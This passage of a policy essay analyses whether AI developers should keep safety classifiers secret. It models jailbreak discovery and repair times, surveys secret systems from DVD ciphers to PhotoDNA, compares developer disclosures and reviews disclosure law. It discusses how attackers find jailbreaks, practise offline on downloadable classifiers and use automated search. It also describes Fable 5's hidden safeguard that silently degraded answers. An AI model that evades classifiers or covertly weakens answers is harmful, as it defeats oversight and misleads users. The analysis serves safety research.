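| Slower discovery | 20 | 5 | 20% | 15 |
| Faster repair | 10 | 2.5 | 20% | 29 |
| Secrecy slows both | 20 | 12 | 38% | 11 |

In the last row, secrecy doubles the time to discovery but also discourages outside reports and more than doubles the time to repair, leaving the developer worse off than at the start. Secrecy reduces the share of time open only if it lengthens the time to discovery by a larger factor than the time to repair. If it lengthens both by the same factor, the share stays the same, which resembles Anderson's symmetry.

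The middle rows have the same total exposure, about 73 days a year, but which one protects better depends on the kind of misuse. Slower discovery gives 15 openings of five days each, and faster repair gives 29 openings of two and a half days. Someone who needs four days of continuous access would succeed only in the first case. Fast repair should therefore be particularly valuable against novices seeking biological weapons, who would probably need access for weeks or months. Slower discovery may be better against an attacker who needs a single answer, such as one working piece of malicious code, because it gives fewer openings.

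Most of R is often the time the developer takes to detect a jailbreak. If an offender keeps a jailbreak private and the developer takes 30 days to detect it and five more to repair it, R is 35 and the safeguard in the first row is open 78% of the time. Cutting the repair to one day lowers this only to 76%, while detecting the jailbreak in 15 days, with the same five-day repair, lowers it to 67%. This is one reason Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. Anthropic says the requirement has lost it some goodwill but lets it study jailbreaks.

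Narrow jailbreaks can have a very short F. Amazon researchers found one for Fable 5 within three days of its public release. On 30 June, 18 days after the US government acted on their report, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5, but a model that stayed online with F at 3 days and R at 18 days would be open to some narrow jailbreak 86% of the time. A developer in that position can't keep every gap closed. Anthropic tries to make sure that the jailbreaks that are easy to find give attackers little of value, and that broad ones take a lot of effort to find.

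The model's weakest assumption is that F stays the same after every repair. Testers needed more time against Anthropic's second design than against its first, so F can rise as a developer learns. It can also fall if attackers get faster. Davies has seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders improved, and AI can now do some of the searching. Anthropic wrote in its September report that obscurity no longer protects unusual computer systems, because AI makes them easy to understand. It was writing about networks that hackers break into, but the same tools could also reduce the time needed to study a hidden classifier.

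Delaying attackers is also useful only up to a point. The UK AI Security Institute argues in its trends report that strong safeguards on the best models create an "adaptation buffer", which gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. In 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once an open model has caught up, an attacker can use it instead, as the hacker in the Talos logs did. For hacking, then, a secret that delays attackers by three months could cover much of the useful period, and a three-year delay is worth little more than a seven-month one.

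## How long earlier secret systems stayed secret

Safety classifiers are too new for anyone to know how long their designs will stay secret. But outsiders have already worked out the hidden mechanisms that companies put into older systems, such as DVD players, travel cards and software that looks for abuse images. Some of these mechanisms stayed secret for less than a year and others for well over a decade.

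### The DVD cipher

In 1996 the film studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), a secret cipher meant to stop people copying films from DVDs. The discs went on sale in early 1997. Every player needed the algorithm and a key to unscramble a film, so hundreds of manufacturers received both, under licences that required confidentiality. The court ruling *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (Kaplan, 2000) recounts that in late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people known only by pseudonyms reverse engineered a licensed player and then wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the protection.

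The secret had lasted about two and a half years, and possibly less. A second ruling, *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (Premo, 2004), quotes messages from July 1999 in which programmers were already discussing reverse engineering CSS. A secret may therefore end before it becomes public, because whoever finds it first may keep quiet. Some of the people looking were ordinary customers. Apparently nobody had a licence to make DVD drives for computers running Linux, so Linux users had set up a forum to find a way around CSS.

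The industry couldn't make CSS secret again. Its lawyers sent 66 letters in November 1999 demanding that websites remove DeCSS, and about 25 of the sites came down. By July 2000, one hacker magazine's list of sites offering the program had grown to nearly 500. Judge Kaplan banned the magazine from posting or linking to the program, under a copyright law against tools for bypassing protection. The California appeal court refused a preliminary injunction under trade-secret law, partly because so many people already had the information.

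Exposure also let outsiders judge the cipher. About a month after DeCSS appeared, Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, reported weaknesses so severe that the discs would have been unprotected even if every player's keys had stayed secret. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, thought the scheme had several serious flaws and the algorithm wasn't very good. The keys were only 40 bits long, so a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would get through all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible keys in just over a second.

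Reviewers could have pointed this out in 1996, when the cipher was still easy to change. By August 2000, the studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD in the United States, and more than five million American households owned players. CSS had no way to cancel a compromised key, so the break in 1999 exposed every title at once, as InternetNews' *Was HD DVD Copy Protection Broken?* explains. The studios continued to use CSS after the break.

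### A travel card and a television cipher

The design of Crypto1, the cipher in the Mifare Classic contactless card, stayed secret much longer. A company now called NXP launched the card in 1994, and London's Oyster card, Boston's CharlieCard and the Dutch OV-chipkaart used it. Researchers reverse engineered the cipher, and its design became public in October 2008, 14 years after the launch. By 2009 cryptographers had published attacks that effectively broke Crypto1, which had 48-bit keys. NXP brought out hardened cards that still worked with existing equipment, but in 2015 a new attack defeated those too.

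Crypto1 stayed secret more than five times as long as CSS, even though it wasn't a strong cipher. A likely reason is that it was built into a chip, whereas CSS also ran as software on home computers, where anyone with the right skills could study it. Hardware also seems to have protected the cipher that European digital television broadcasters adopted in 1994. Its designers didn't intend it to run as software, and important details stayed secret until 2002, when someone released a program that contained it and others took the program apart. Broadcasters kept using the cipher for years afterwards, so a system can remain useful after it is exposed.

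### PhotoDNA

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image, and it stays almost the same if someone resizes or compresses the image. Online services hash uploaded images and compare the results with a list of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the most widely used of these systems, PhotoDNA, in 2009.

According to *Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, organisations had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get the PhotoDNA software, and the terms of Microsoft's cloud version restrict access even to scan results. These rules also restricted people with good reasons to examine the software. OSNews reports that Neal Krawetz, a forensics expert who regularly reports abuse images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, reverse engineered PhotoDNA after the centre refused to countersign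 the agreements.

A compiled copy of PhotoDNA leaked in 2021, after 12 years. Outsiders could then run the program, but they still couldn't easily see how it worked. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that it held up fairly well against attackers who saw only its outputs. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (March 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same outputs, and reported that attacks which had taken hours on parallel machines now took seconds or minutes on a laptop. Better methods may explain part of that improvement, but the difficulty of understanding the compiled program seems to have provided almost five more years of partial protection. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

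For most of this time, outsiders could not check what the owners said about PhotoDNA. Microsoft said that nobody could recreate an image from its hash, but Athalye used the leaked copy to recover rough faces and body shapes from hashes in *Inverting PhotoDNA*. The European Commission wrote in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

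They also looked for false matches, and found different, unaltered images with nearly identical hashes after hashing between about 25,000 and 131,000 images, depending on how close a match they required. Such matches are rare per comparison, because 131,000 images form about 8.6 billion pairs. But a service that compares a billion uploads with a million known hashes makes a million billion comparisons. At one false match per 8.6 billion comparisons, it would get more than 100,000 false matches. Services usually have people check matches before acting, which limits the harm.

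Publishing the design of a perceptual hash hasn't obviously made it weaker. Facebook released its own, PDQ, in 2019, and Prokos and colleagues found it somewhat harder than PhotoDNA to trick into a false match. A single comparison between two different designs can't settle whether openness helped.

### NeuralHash

Apple announced on 5 August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known abuse images before uploading them, a plan that the blogger giovanh (2021) called global phone surveillance. The check used NeuralHash, a perceptual hash computed by a neural network. Apple described the system in detail, but outsiders had to extract the network from a phone. Schneier (2021) reported in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that they had done so by 18 August and had found two images with the same hash.

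The network had been in iOS 14.3, which Apple released in December 2020. It went unnoticed on customers' phones for about eight months, but people found it in less than two weeks once they knew to look for it. A secret may last a long time only because nobody is interested in it, and its owner can easily mistake that for good protection.

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism, much of it about privacy, so the reverse engineering may not have been the deciding factor. The code is still on Apple's devices, and the company hasn't said what it is for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found that photographs of different people's faces began to share a hash after about 65,000 images. In theory, with a hash of that length, this shouldn't happen until about 280 trillion images. Apple reproduced their results. Its plan required several matches before anyone reviewed an account, so one accidental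 match wouldn't have been enough to accuse someone.

### What the years depended on

| | In use from | Secret ended | Time gained | Could the owner replace it? | Outside review beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | Early 1997 | October 1999 | About 2½ years | Not without abandoning existing players | Licensees only |
| Mifare Classic | 1994 | October 2008 | 14 years | Slowly, card by card | No public design to review |
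| PhotoDNA | 2009 | 2021 (program), 2026 (mathematics) | 12 to 17 years | Probably, but every hash list would need recomputing | Limited by confidentiality agreements |
| NeuralHash | December 2020 | August 2021 | 8 months | Yes, by a software update | A published description, without the network |

How long these systems stayed secret seems to have depended mostly on how easily outsiders could obtain the mechanism and how much they wanted to. These factors resemble Swire's variables, such as how often people attack. Design quality apparently mattered little, since the weak cipher in Mifare Classic stayed secret longer than every other system here except PhotoDNA.

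A long-lasting secret can also make the eventual failure more expensive. Each year that CSS or Crypto1 stayed hidden, more people bought discs, players and cards that depended on it, and nobody outside could warn them. An owner whose secret lasts ten years should probably use some of that time to prepare a replacement.

### Secrets that the owner keeps renewing

AACS, the successor to CSS, protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. It used a public cipher with 128-bit keys and hid only the keys, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. But players had to contain keys, and attackers extracted some from player software. The studios could respond by making new discs that a compromised player's keys could not decrypt. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) argues that the value of this defence depends on how quickly the studios cancel each leaked key.

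Replacing compromised keys was slow in practice. Issuing new keys is quick, but Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, explains that the player software also had to be restructured to hide them better, so the first response took several months. The blog expected attackers to extract the new keys within about a month, and they had broken the updated system by 18 May 2007. If attackers need one month and the owner needs three, the system is compromised 75% of the time. Even after a key was cancelled, anyone who had it could still copy discs already sold.

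An owner who replaced secrets faster could do much better. Suppose a fixed secret lasts 14 years in a system that people use for 30. It protects the system for 47% of that time. If attackers instead find each version of a changing secret in 30 days, and the owner replaces it seven days later, the system is protected 81% of the time. The owner can therefore accept a short life for each version if they can replace it quickly.

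The 81% figure depends on attackers starting from nothing each time. Freedom to Tinker expected AACS attackers to be better organised in the second round and to know more about how players stored their keys. If each round takes attackers half as long as the one before, the fourth secret lasts less than four days and the system is open about 65% of the time. AI developers face the same difficulty when they retrain a classifier on similar data, although unlike the studios they have no old discs left in circulation.

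Spam filters also rely on repeated change. One of Lowd and Meek's simulated attacks typically took 25,000 queries. A spammer sending 1,000 test messages a day would need 25 days to make that many, and an operator who retrains the filter daily would change it 25 times in that period. How much this hinders the spammer depends on how much the versions differ, and Rashid and Such's results with changing malware detectors are a reason to expect only a modest effect.

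Online game companies sometimes delay bans for cheating and issue them in batches. Like delayed bans on AI accounts, this hides what triggered each ban, so the company can use the same detection method for longer. If a cheat's maker needs ten rounds of testing, the work takes ten days when each ban arrives within a day, but could take ten months when bans are issued monthly. Honest players have to put up with the cheats in the meantime, but such a delay is easier to accept in a game than in a safeguard against weapons.

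### The secrets that nobody writes about

These histories are a biased sample, because people rarely write about a secret system unless someone exposes it. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance each year of uncovering each system, so that the average secret lasts 20 years. After 20 years they will have uncovered about 64% of the systems, and those secrets will have lasted less than nine years on average. A historian who studied only the exposed systems would underestimate the average by more than half.

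These systems were also unusually easy to take apart, because customers owned the players, cards and phones, and many organisations had copies of PhotoDNA. A developer that runs a classifier only on its own servers gives nobody a copy, so the weights may well stay secret for longer than CSS did, unless someone steals them or staff leak them. But attackers may not need the weights if they can test the classifier from outside, just as airline passengers could test the secret screening profile without seeing it.

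## What developers publish and withhold, and what the law asks

AI developers that run classifiers on their own servers can hide almost everything about them, but the large developers all publish something. They usually disclose the policy, the general design and a few error rates, and withhold the thresholds, the weights of the classifiers that protect their best models, and any weaknesses they haven't fixed. When they explain an omission, they mostly cite commercial secrecy and the risk of helping attackers, often together, so outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a particular omission.

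### Fable 5's cybersecurity rules

When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in the summer of 2026, it published the four categories that the model's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish. Two of them cover dual-use work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
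| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, assessing industrial control systems | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and malware | Allow it |

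A security team learns from these categories that Fable 5 should help it take malware apart but not write an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The team also learns that these classifiers don't cover fraud, cheating in games or web scraping, although other classifiers may block some of them.

The team still can't tell how often the model will refuse its work. Anthropic gives no percentage for the "large fraction" of low-risk requests it blocks as a safety margin, and the team would plan very differently for 20% than for 70%.

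One of Anthropic's rules is hard to apply even with the full text. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, because defenders gain more from those discoveries than attackers do, but it wants to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone finds it, and which searches are allowed changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. So a developer can publish its full policy and still leave honest users unable to predict individual decisions.

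Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and doesn't regard tricks for extracting them as a security risk. xAI began publishing the prompts for its Grok models in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up South African racial politics in unrelated answers. Outsiders can now spot changes in the published prompts, but they can't see what a classifier adds to a prompt during a conversation, as Anthropic's response steering does.

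### Two methods disclosed in October 2026

Anthropic's post on self-assessment describes in some detail how Claude judges each conversation after responding. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether it refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Anthropic had used the method since June, so it did not disclose it for about four months. During that time, Anthropic used it to find large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

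The post includes only a sample wording "for illustration", not the real instruction. This is sensible because other developers can copy the method without the real wording, while an attacker who had it could use it to practice attacks on another model.

The published rates, 78% detection with 1% false positives, aren't enough to work out what share of flags are correct, because that also depends on how common harmful conversations are. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 7% of flags are correct, but if one in 100,000 is, fewer than 0.1% are. Outsiders need to know that frequency to judge how much work the flags create for reviewers and how many honest users' conversations reviewers will read.

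Anthropic estimates that its new defences cut distillers' harvest by 90 to 99%. That range is wide, since distillers would still get ten times as much after a 90% cut as after a 99% cut. The figures may also leave out distillers that Anthropic hasn't detected.

The company also measured how much hiding a model's full reasoning hinders distillation. 许 reports that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full written reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding test, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%, or 8.6 percentage points lower. How much the summaries still helped depends on what the same model would have scored without them.

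Anthropic disclosed these defences, even though distillers can read about them too, to show other developers that they work. Distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker defences. Anthropic also said that turning distillers away had cost it meaningful revenue, on traffic of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Publishing the method may persuade competitors to give up similar revenue. Swire expected the owners of secret systems to ignore the benefit of disclosure to others, but in this case Anthropic shares in that benefit.

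### What Anthropic redacts and who sees it

Anthropic has removed passages from its longer safety documents and has stated its reasons several times. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, along with commercially sensitive text where disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly the same wording.

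Anthropic removes text that raises the risk of misuse, however useful it might be to the public, but it should publish a commercial secret if the public would benefit enough. Anthropic makes both judgements itself, and readers can't check them without seeing the text.

Other documents describe the grounds for redaction more loosely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, mentions redactions to protect details of training methods and of the organisations the company works with. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its safety goals, is redacted partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors", a reason that could cover almost any description of a safeguard.

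The full roadmap goes to every full-time employee, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Casual attackers probably won't learn a secret shared that widely, but if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, it seems safer to follow Bellovin's advice and assume that the opponent already has the details.

Letting outside reviewers read redacted text can partly make up for withholding it from the public. Anthropic showed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, everything it had redacted from the pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For the Opus 4.6 report, it promised to give "some external reviewers" access to the redacted text and ask them to comment.

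One entry in the table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it is about. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the report with five passages withheld from the public, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where nonpublic evidence influenced its conclusions, so that readers can see which ones they have to take on trust.

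Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the changes to the company's scaling policy. The policy now requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to a summary by the brokerage Webull. A marked redaction lets reviewers and journalists ask what is missing, which they can't do if the company silently rewrites the passage.

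Published test results can also mislead even when nothing is redacted. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that the four people who completed all eight questions in its public challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. But the challenge tested an earlier system than the one Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. Without that warning, readers would probably have assumed the 50-hour average applied to the deployed system.

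### A gap that no published design revealed

Anthropic manually vets customers before exempting them from its classifiers, but for 11 months about 50,000 contractors rated and tested its models without any blocking classifiers for biological weapons. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. The Next Web reports that the contractors produced around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic fixed this in April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

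After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate testing, which left 62. That small remainder is reassuring, but it relies on one model's judgement of a very large number of messages.

Anthropic disclosed the gap about four months after closing it. By then the information was useless to attackers, but in 2025 they could have used it to choose where to apply for work. Outsiders could not have found the gap themselves, because a description of a classifier doesn't show which traffic passes through it. An auditor with access to internal records might have found it by comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier decisions.

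In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose, and considered this good news, assuming the company hadn't left out something worse. But a developer that reports its failures can look less careful than one that reports none, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the second developer is better run or discloses less.

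### How other developers compare

The table covers documents that six developers published in 2025 and 2026, along with some older classifiers that remain available.

| | Policy | Design | Safeguard weights anyone can download | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage policy and detailed cyber categories | Research papers and posts | None | For selected classifiers |
| OpenAI | Usage policies | Outlined in system cards | gpt-oss-safeguard, but not its own monitors | Some, in system cards |
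| Google | Prohibited-use policy | Research papers on Gemini | ShieldGemma, but not Gemini's own classifiers | Some, in research papers |
| Meta | Usage policy and hazard categories | Described for Llama Guard | Llama Guard | On model cards |
| xAI | Acceptable-use policy | Topics that its filters cover | None | Some, on Grok 4's model card |
| DeepSeek | Categories in its screening prompt | Keyword match, then review by a model | The reviewing model, but not the keyword list | Results with and without the system |

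OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides whether an exchange concerns biology, and if it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. OpenAI doesn't publish the settings of either. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows it to redact or summarise its disclosures about safeguards, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

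The GPT-5 card also shows how a developer can disclose a weakness without helping anyone exploit it. OpenAI wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals, including one that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing that one but didn't describe the technique. It added that anyone developing the attack on an ordinary account would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. Readers can't check this, because the card doesn't give the number of flags that leads to a ban.

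Late disclosure can matter as much as incomplete disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining the delay by saying it considered the release experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. People had to decide whether to use these models in the first weeks without the developer's account of the safeguards.

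DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has described part of its safeguards in unusual detail. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, it explained that its online service compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends any match to another model, DeepSeek-V3, for review. It also published the prompt that tells V3 how to judge the conversation. V3's weights are public too, so an outsider can reproduce most of the review step. DeepSeek withheld the keyword list and gave no reason. The disclosure has a practical purpose, because anyone can run R1 on their own machines and would need a similar system to make the service safer.

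Developers are hard to compare because each chooses its own tests and units. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first decide who a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. They also call for more consistent and comparable disclosures. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published recommendations on the subject, and Allison-Hope advises it. As an example of a report with a clear audience, they cite Anthropic's survey of misuse, which the company writes for governments, security teams and other developers.

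The same test could improve the disclosure of safeguards. A hospital choosing a model needs the false-positive rate on medical questions, and a government laboratory needs the classifier itself. An overall error rate on the developer's own test set helps neither much.

### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of a safety classifier, usually one they offer to other companies rather than the one that guards their own best model. Meta's first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is a language model that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe and identifies the category of harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", and lets whoever runs it decide whether to block such material.

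A company can keep some settings private even when it uses a classifier with public weights. With Llama Guard, for example, it can use the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score and choose its own threshold for blocking requests. Two companies with the same classifier may therefore block different requests.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, gives the company that runs it even more control. Earlier classifiers learned one policy in training, whereas this model reads a written policy along with each piece of content and reasons about whether the content breaks it. The company running the model can change its rules in minutes without retraining, and can keep them private even though the weights are public.

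This resembles the arrangement Kerckhoffs wanted, with a public mechanism and a secret that is easy to replace, except that a policy makes a poor key because attackers can guess most of what a rule against malware contains. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform this more flexible approach, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive.

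The case for publishing a classifier's weights is that anyone can then test it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether it blocks harmless medical questions more often in Swahili than in English. With the weights, the researcher could test 100,000 questions in under three hours on a machine that checks ten a second. On a hosted service, the same test might get the researcher's account suspended, and the developer could change the classifier halfway through. Other researchers can also repeat a test on identical weights, which makes the result easier to trust.

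Small companies also benefit, since few of them could train their own classifier. Meta's published results help them choose. The model card for Llama Guard 3 gives a false-positive rate of 4% on an English test set, equivalent to 40,000 wrongful blocks per million harmless requests. Ordinary traffic probably doesn't resemble the test set, but a company can download the classifier and measure the rate on its own traffic before using it.

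Anyone can also practise on a private copy of a public classifier without being detected by the developer's monitoring. Suppose that finding a gap takes 25,000 attempts and the classifier blocks half of them. On a hosted service that bans an account after 20 blocks, the attacker would use up 625 accounts. On a private copy, at ten attempts a second, the work would take about 42 minutes.

Attackers may not need much skill. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated system for finding jailbreaks with human testers who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers for rewards between April and September. The system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months. Anthropic published the results but not the jailbreaks. A developer can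 use such a system to find faults before release, but an attacker with a similar system and a downloaded classifier could search for just as long.

The danger depends on how closely the public classifier resembles the one a company uses. If the company runs Llama Guard unchanged, an attack that works on the attacker's own copy will usually work on the company's, unless the threshold differs. If the company has retrained the classifier or added other layers, the attack may fail, but McKenzie and colleagues' results with a stand-in classifier suggest it will sometimes still work.

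Publishing a classifier's weights seems a good choice when it moderates insults or spam, because a successful attack does limited harm and the classifier's mistakes affect many honest people. For classifiers that guard against weapons misuse, sharing the weights with a few outside laboratories is easier to defend than publishing them. A developer could also publish a classifier after retiring it, but should first check how many attacks on the old version still work on its replacement.

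### What the law requires

Until recently, developers made nearly all these choices voluntarily. Four sets of rules in Europe and the United States now bear on them.

| | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Voluntary since July 2025; EU enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
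| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Whatever it must redact for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, after amendment | Much the same as SB 53, after amendment | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Reasons to each affected user, and regular reports on moderation | No general exception for reasons to users | Fully in force since February 2024 |

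Developers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, while the public gets summaries that describe the risks and safeguards at a high level. Under Swire's model, regulators should get much more detail than the public, as they do here, when the details would help both attackers and defenders.

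OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

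SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts information to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and to keep the original for five years. An entry like "[Appendix redacted]" would probably not meet this requirement. But Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so the rule may not apply to redactions in its voluntary risk reports.

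Developers can also easily avoid the duty to explain redactions by omitting details instead of redacting them. For example, a developer that never mentions its classifier's threshold probably doesn't have to explain the omission, because the law requires it to describe its approach to safeguards but not their settings. A strict rule on redactions could therefore encourage vaguer documents.

The law might not have required Anthropic to disclose the gap in classifier coverage of its contractor traffic either. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it defines misuse incidents by the harm that results, so a classifier being off for 11 months without anyone coming to harm doesn't seem to qualify. However, the law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, and a public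 claim that the classifiers covered all traffic could have broken that rule.

New York's RAISE Act began with stronger requirements. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions", for example to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, and to give state officials a much fuller version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York law keeps a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and creates a state office to oversee developers.

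These three laws and codes contain little about the person whose request a classifier has blocked. The Digital Services Act contains more, but it was written with social media and other hosting services in mind. When such a service removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking its rules, it must tell the user which rule applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how to appeal. The only broad exception is for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, such as spam. Services above a certain size must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rates.

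If these duties applied fully to chatbots, delayed bans would become harder to use. A service could still wait before banning someone, but it would then have to explain the ban as precisely as is reasonably possible, which may reveal the conversation that triggered it. The words "reasonably possible" leave some room to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they would hardly permit a ban with no explanation.

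Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. A hosting service stores information its users provide, while a chatbot mostly produces new text. Suspending an account with years of saved conversations looks fairly close to what the act covers. Refusing to answer one question about a virus is further from it, since the developer hasn't removed anything the user posted.

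## Two disputes over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one group of its safeguards weakened the model's answers. Unlike a refusal, this gave users no sign that a safeguard had acted. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about two days. On 12 June the US government issued an order that took the model offline because of a reported bypass that almost no outsider had read about.

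### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The hidden safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage that described it, but Willison (2026) copied the original. Fable 5's other new safeguards, including the one against distillation, visibly blocked a request or passed it to a weaker model. The hidden safeguard let Fable 5 answer but reduced the quality of its answers, for example by altering the prompt. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

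These small percentages could still matter a lot to the organisations concerned. The safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests if they sent an average amount of traffic, and about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company wanted a safeguard that would also work on people willing to violate those terms. According to the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic worries about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

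*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) is an objection from the developer of a small travel app who trains his own ranking system. If Claude gave him bad advice about that system, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic had given examples of frontier development but no clear boundary, and ordinary companies now use methods that only AI laboratories used a few years ago.

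Suppose the safeguard spoils one in 1,000 of a company's answers, and the model makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of the rest. The safeguard then causes only about 2% of the bad answers, but the company doesn't know which ones, so it has some reason to suspect all of them. The blogger mkotlikov made the related point in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that if adversaries can't see a safeguard, neither can the customers it affects by mistake.

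Customers can reject a condition if they know it applies to them. Fable 5 data, for example, is stored for 30 days, or up to two years if Anthropic flags a violation, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model for this reason. A company that couldn't find out whether the hidden safeguard affected its work had much less information for such a decision.

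A tester who gets a low score on an evaluation needs to know whether the model or a safeguard caused it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, although both use the same underlying model. Anthropic could explain the gap because it knew that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a safeguard and continued on Claude Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had invisibly weakened those answers instead, Fable 5 would have looked to an outside tester like a slightly worse model.

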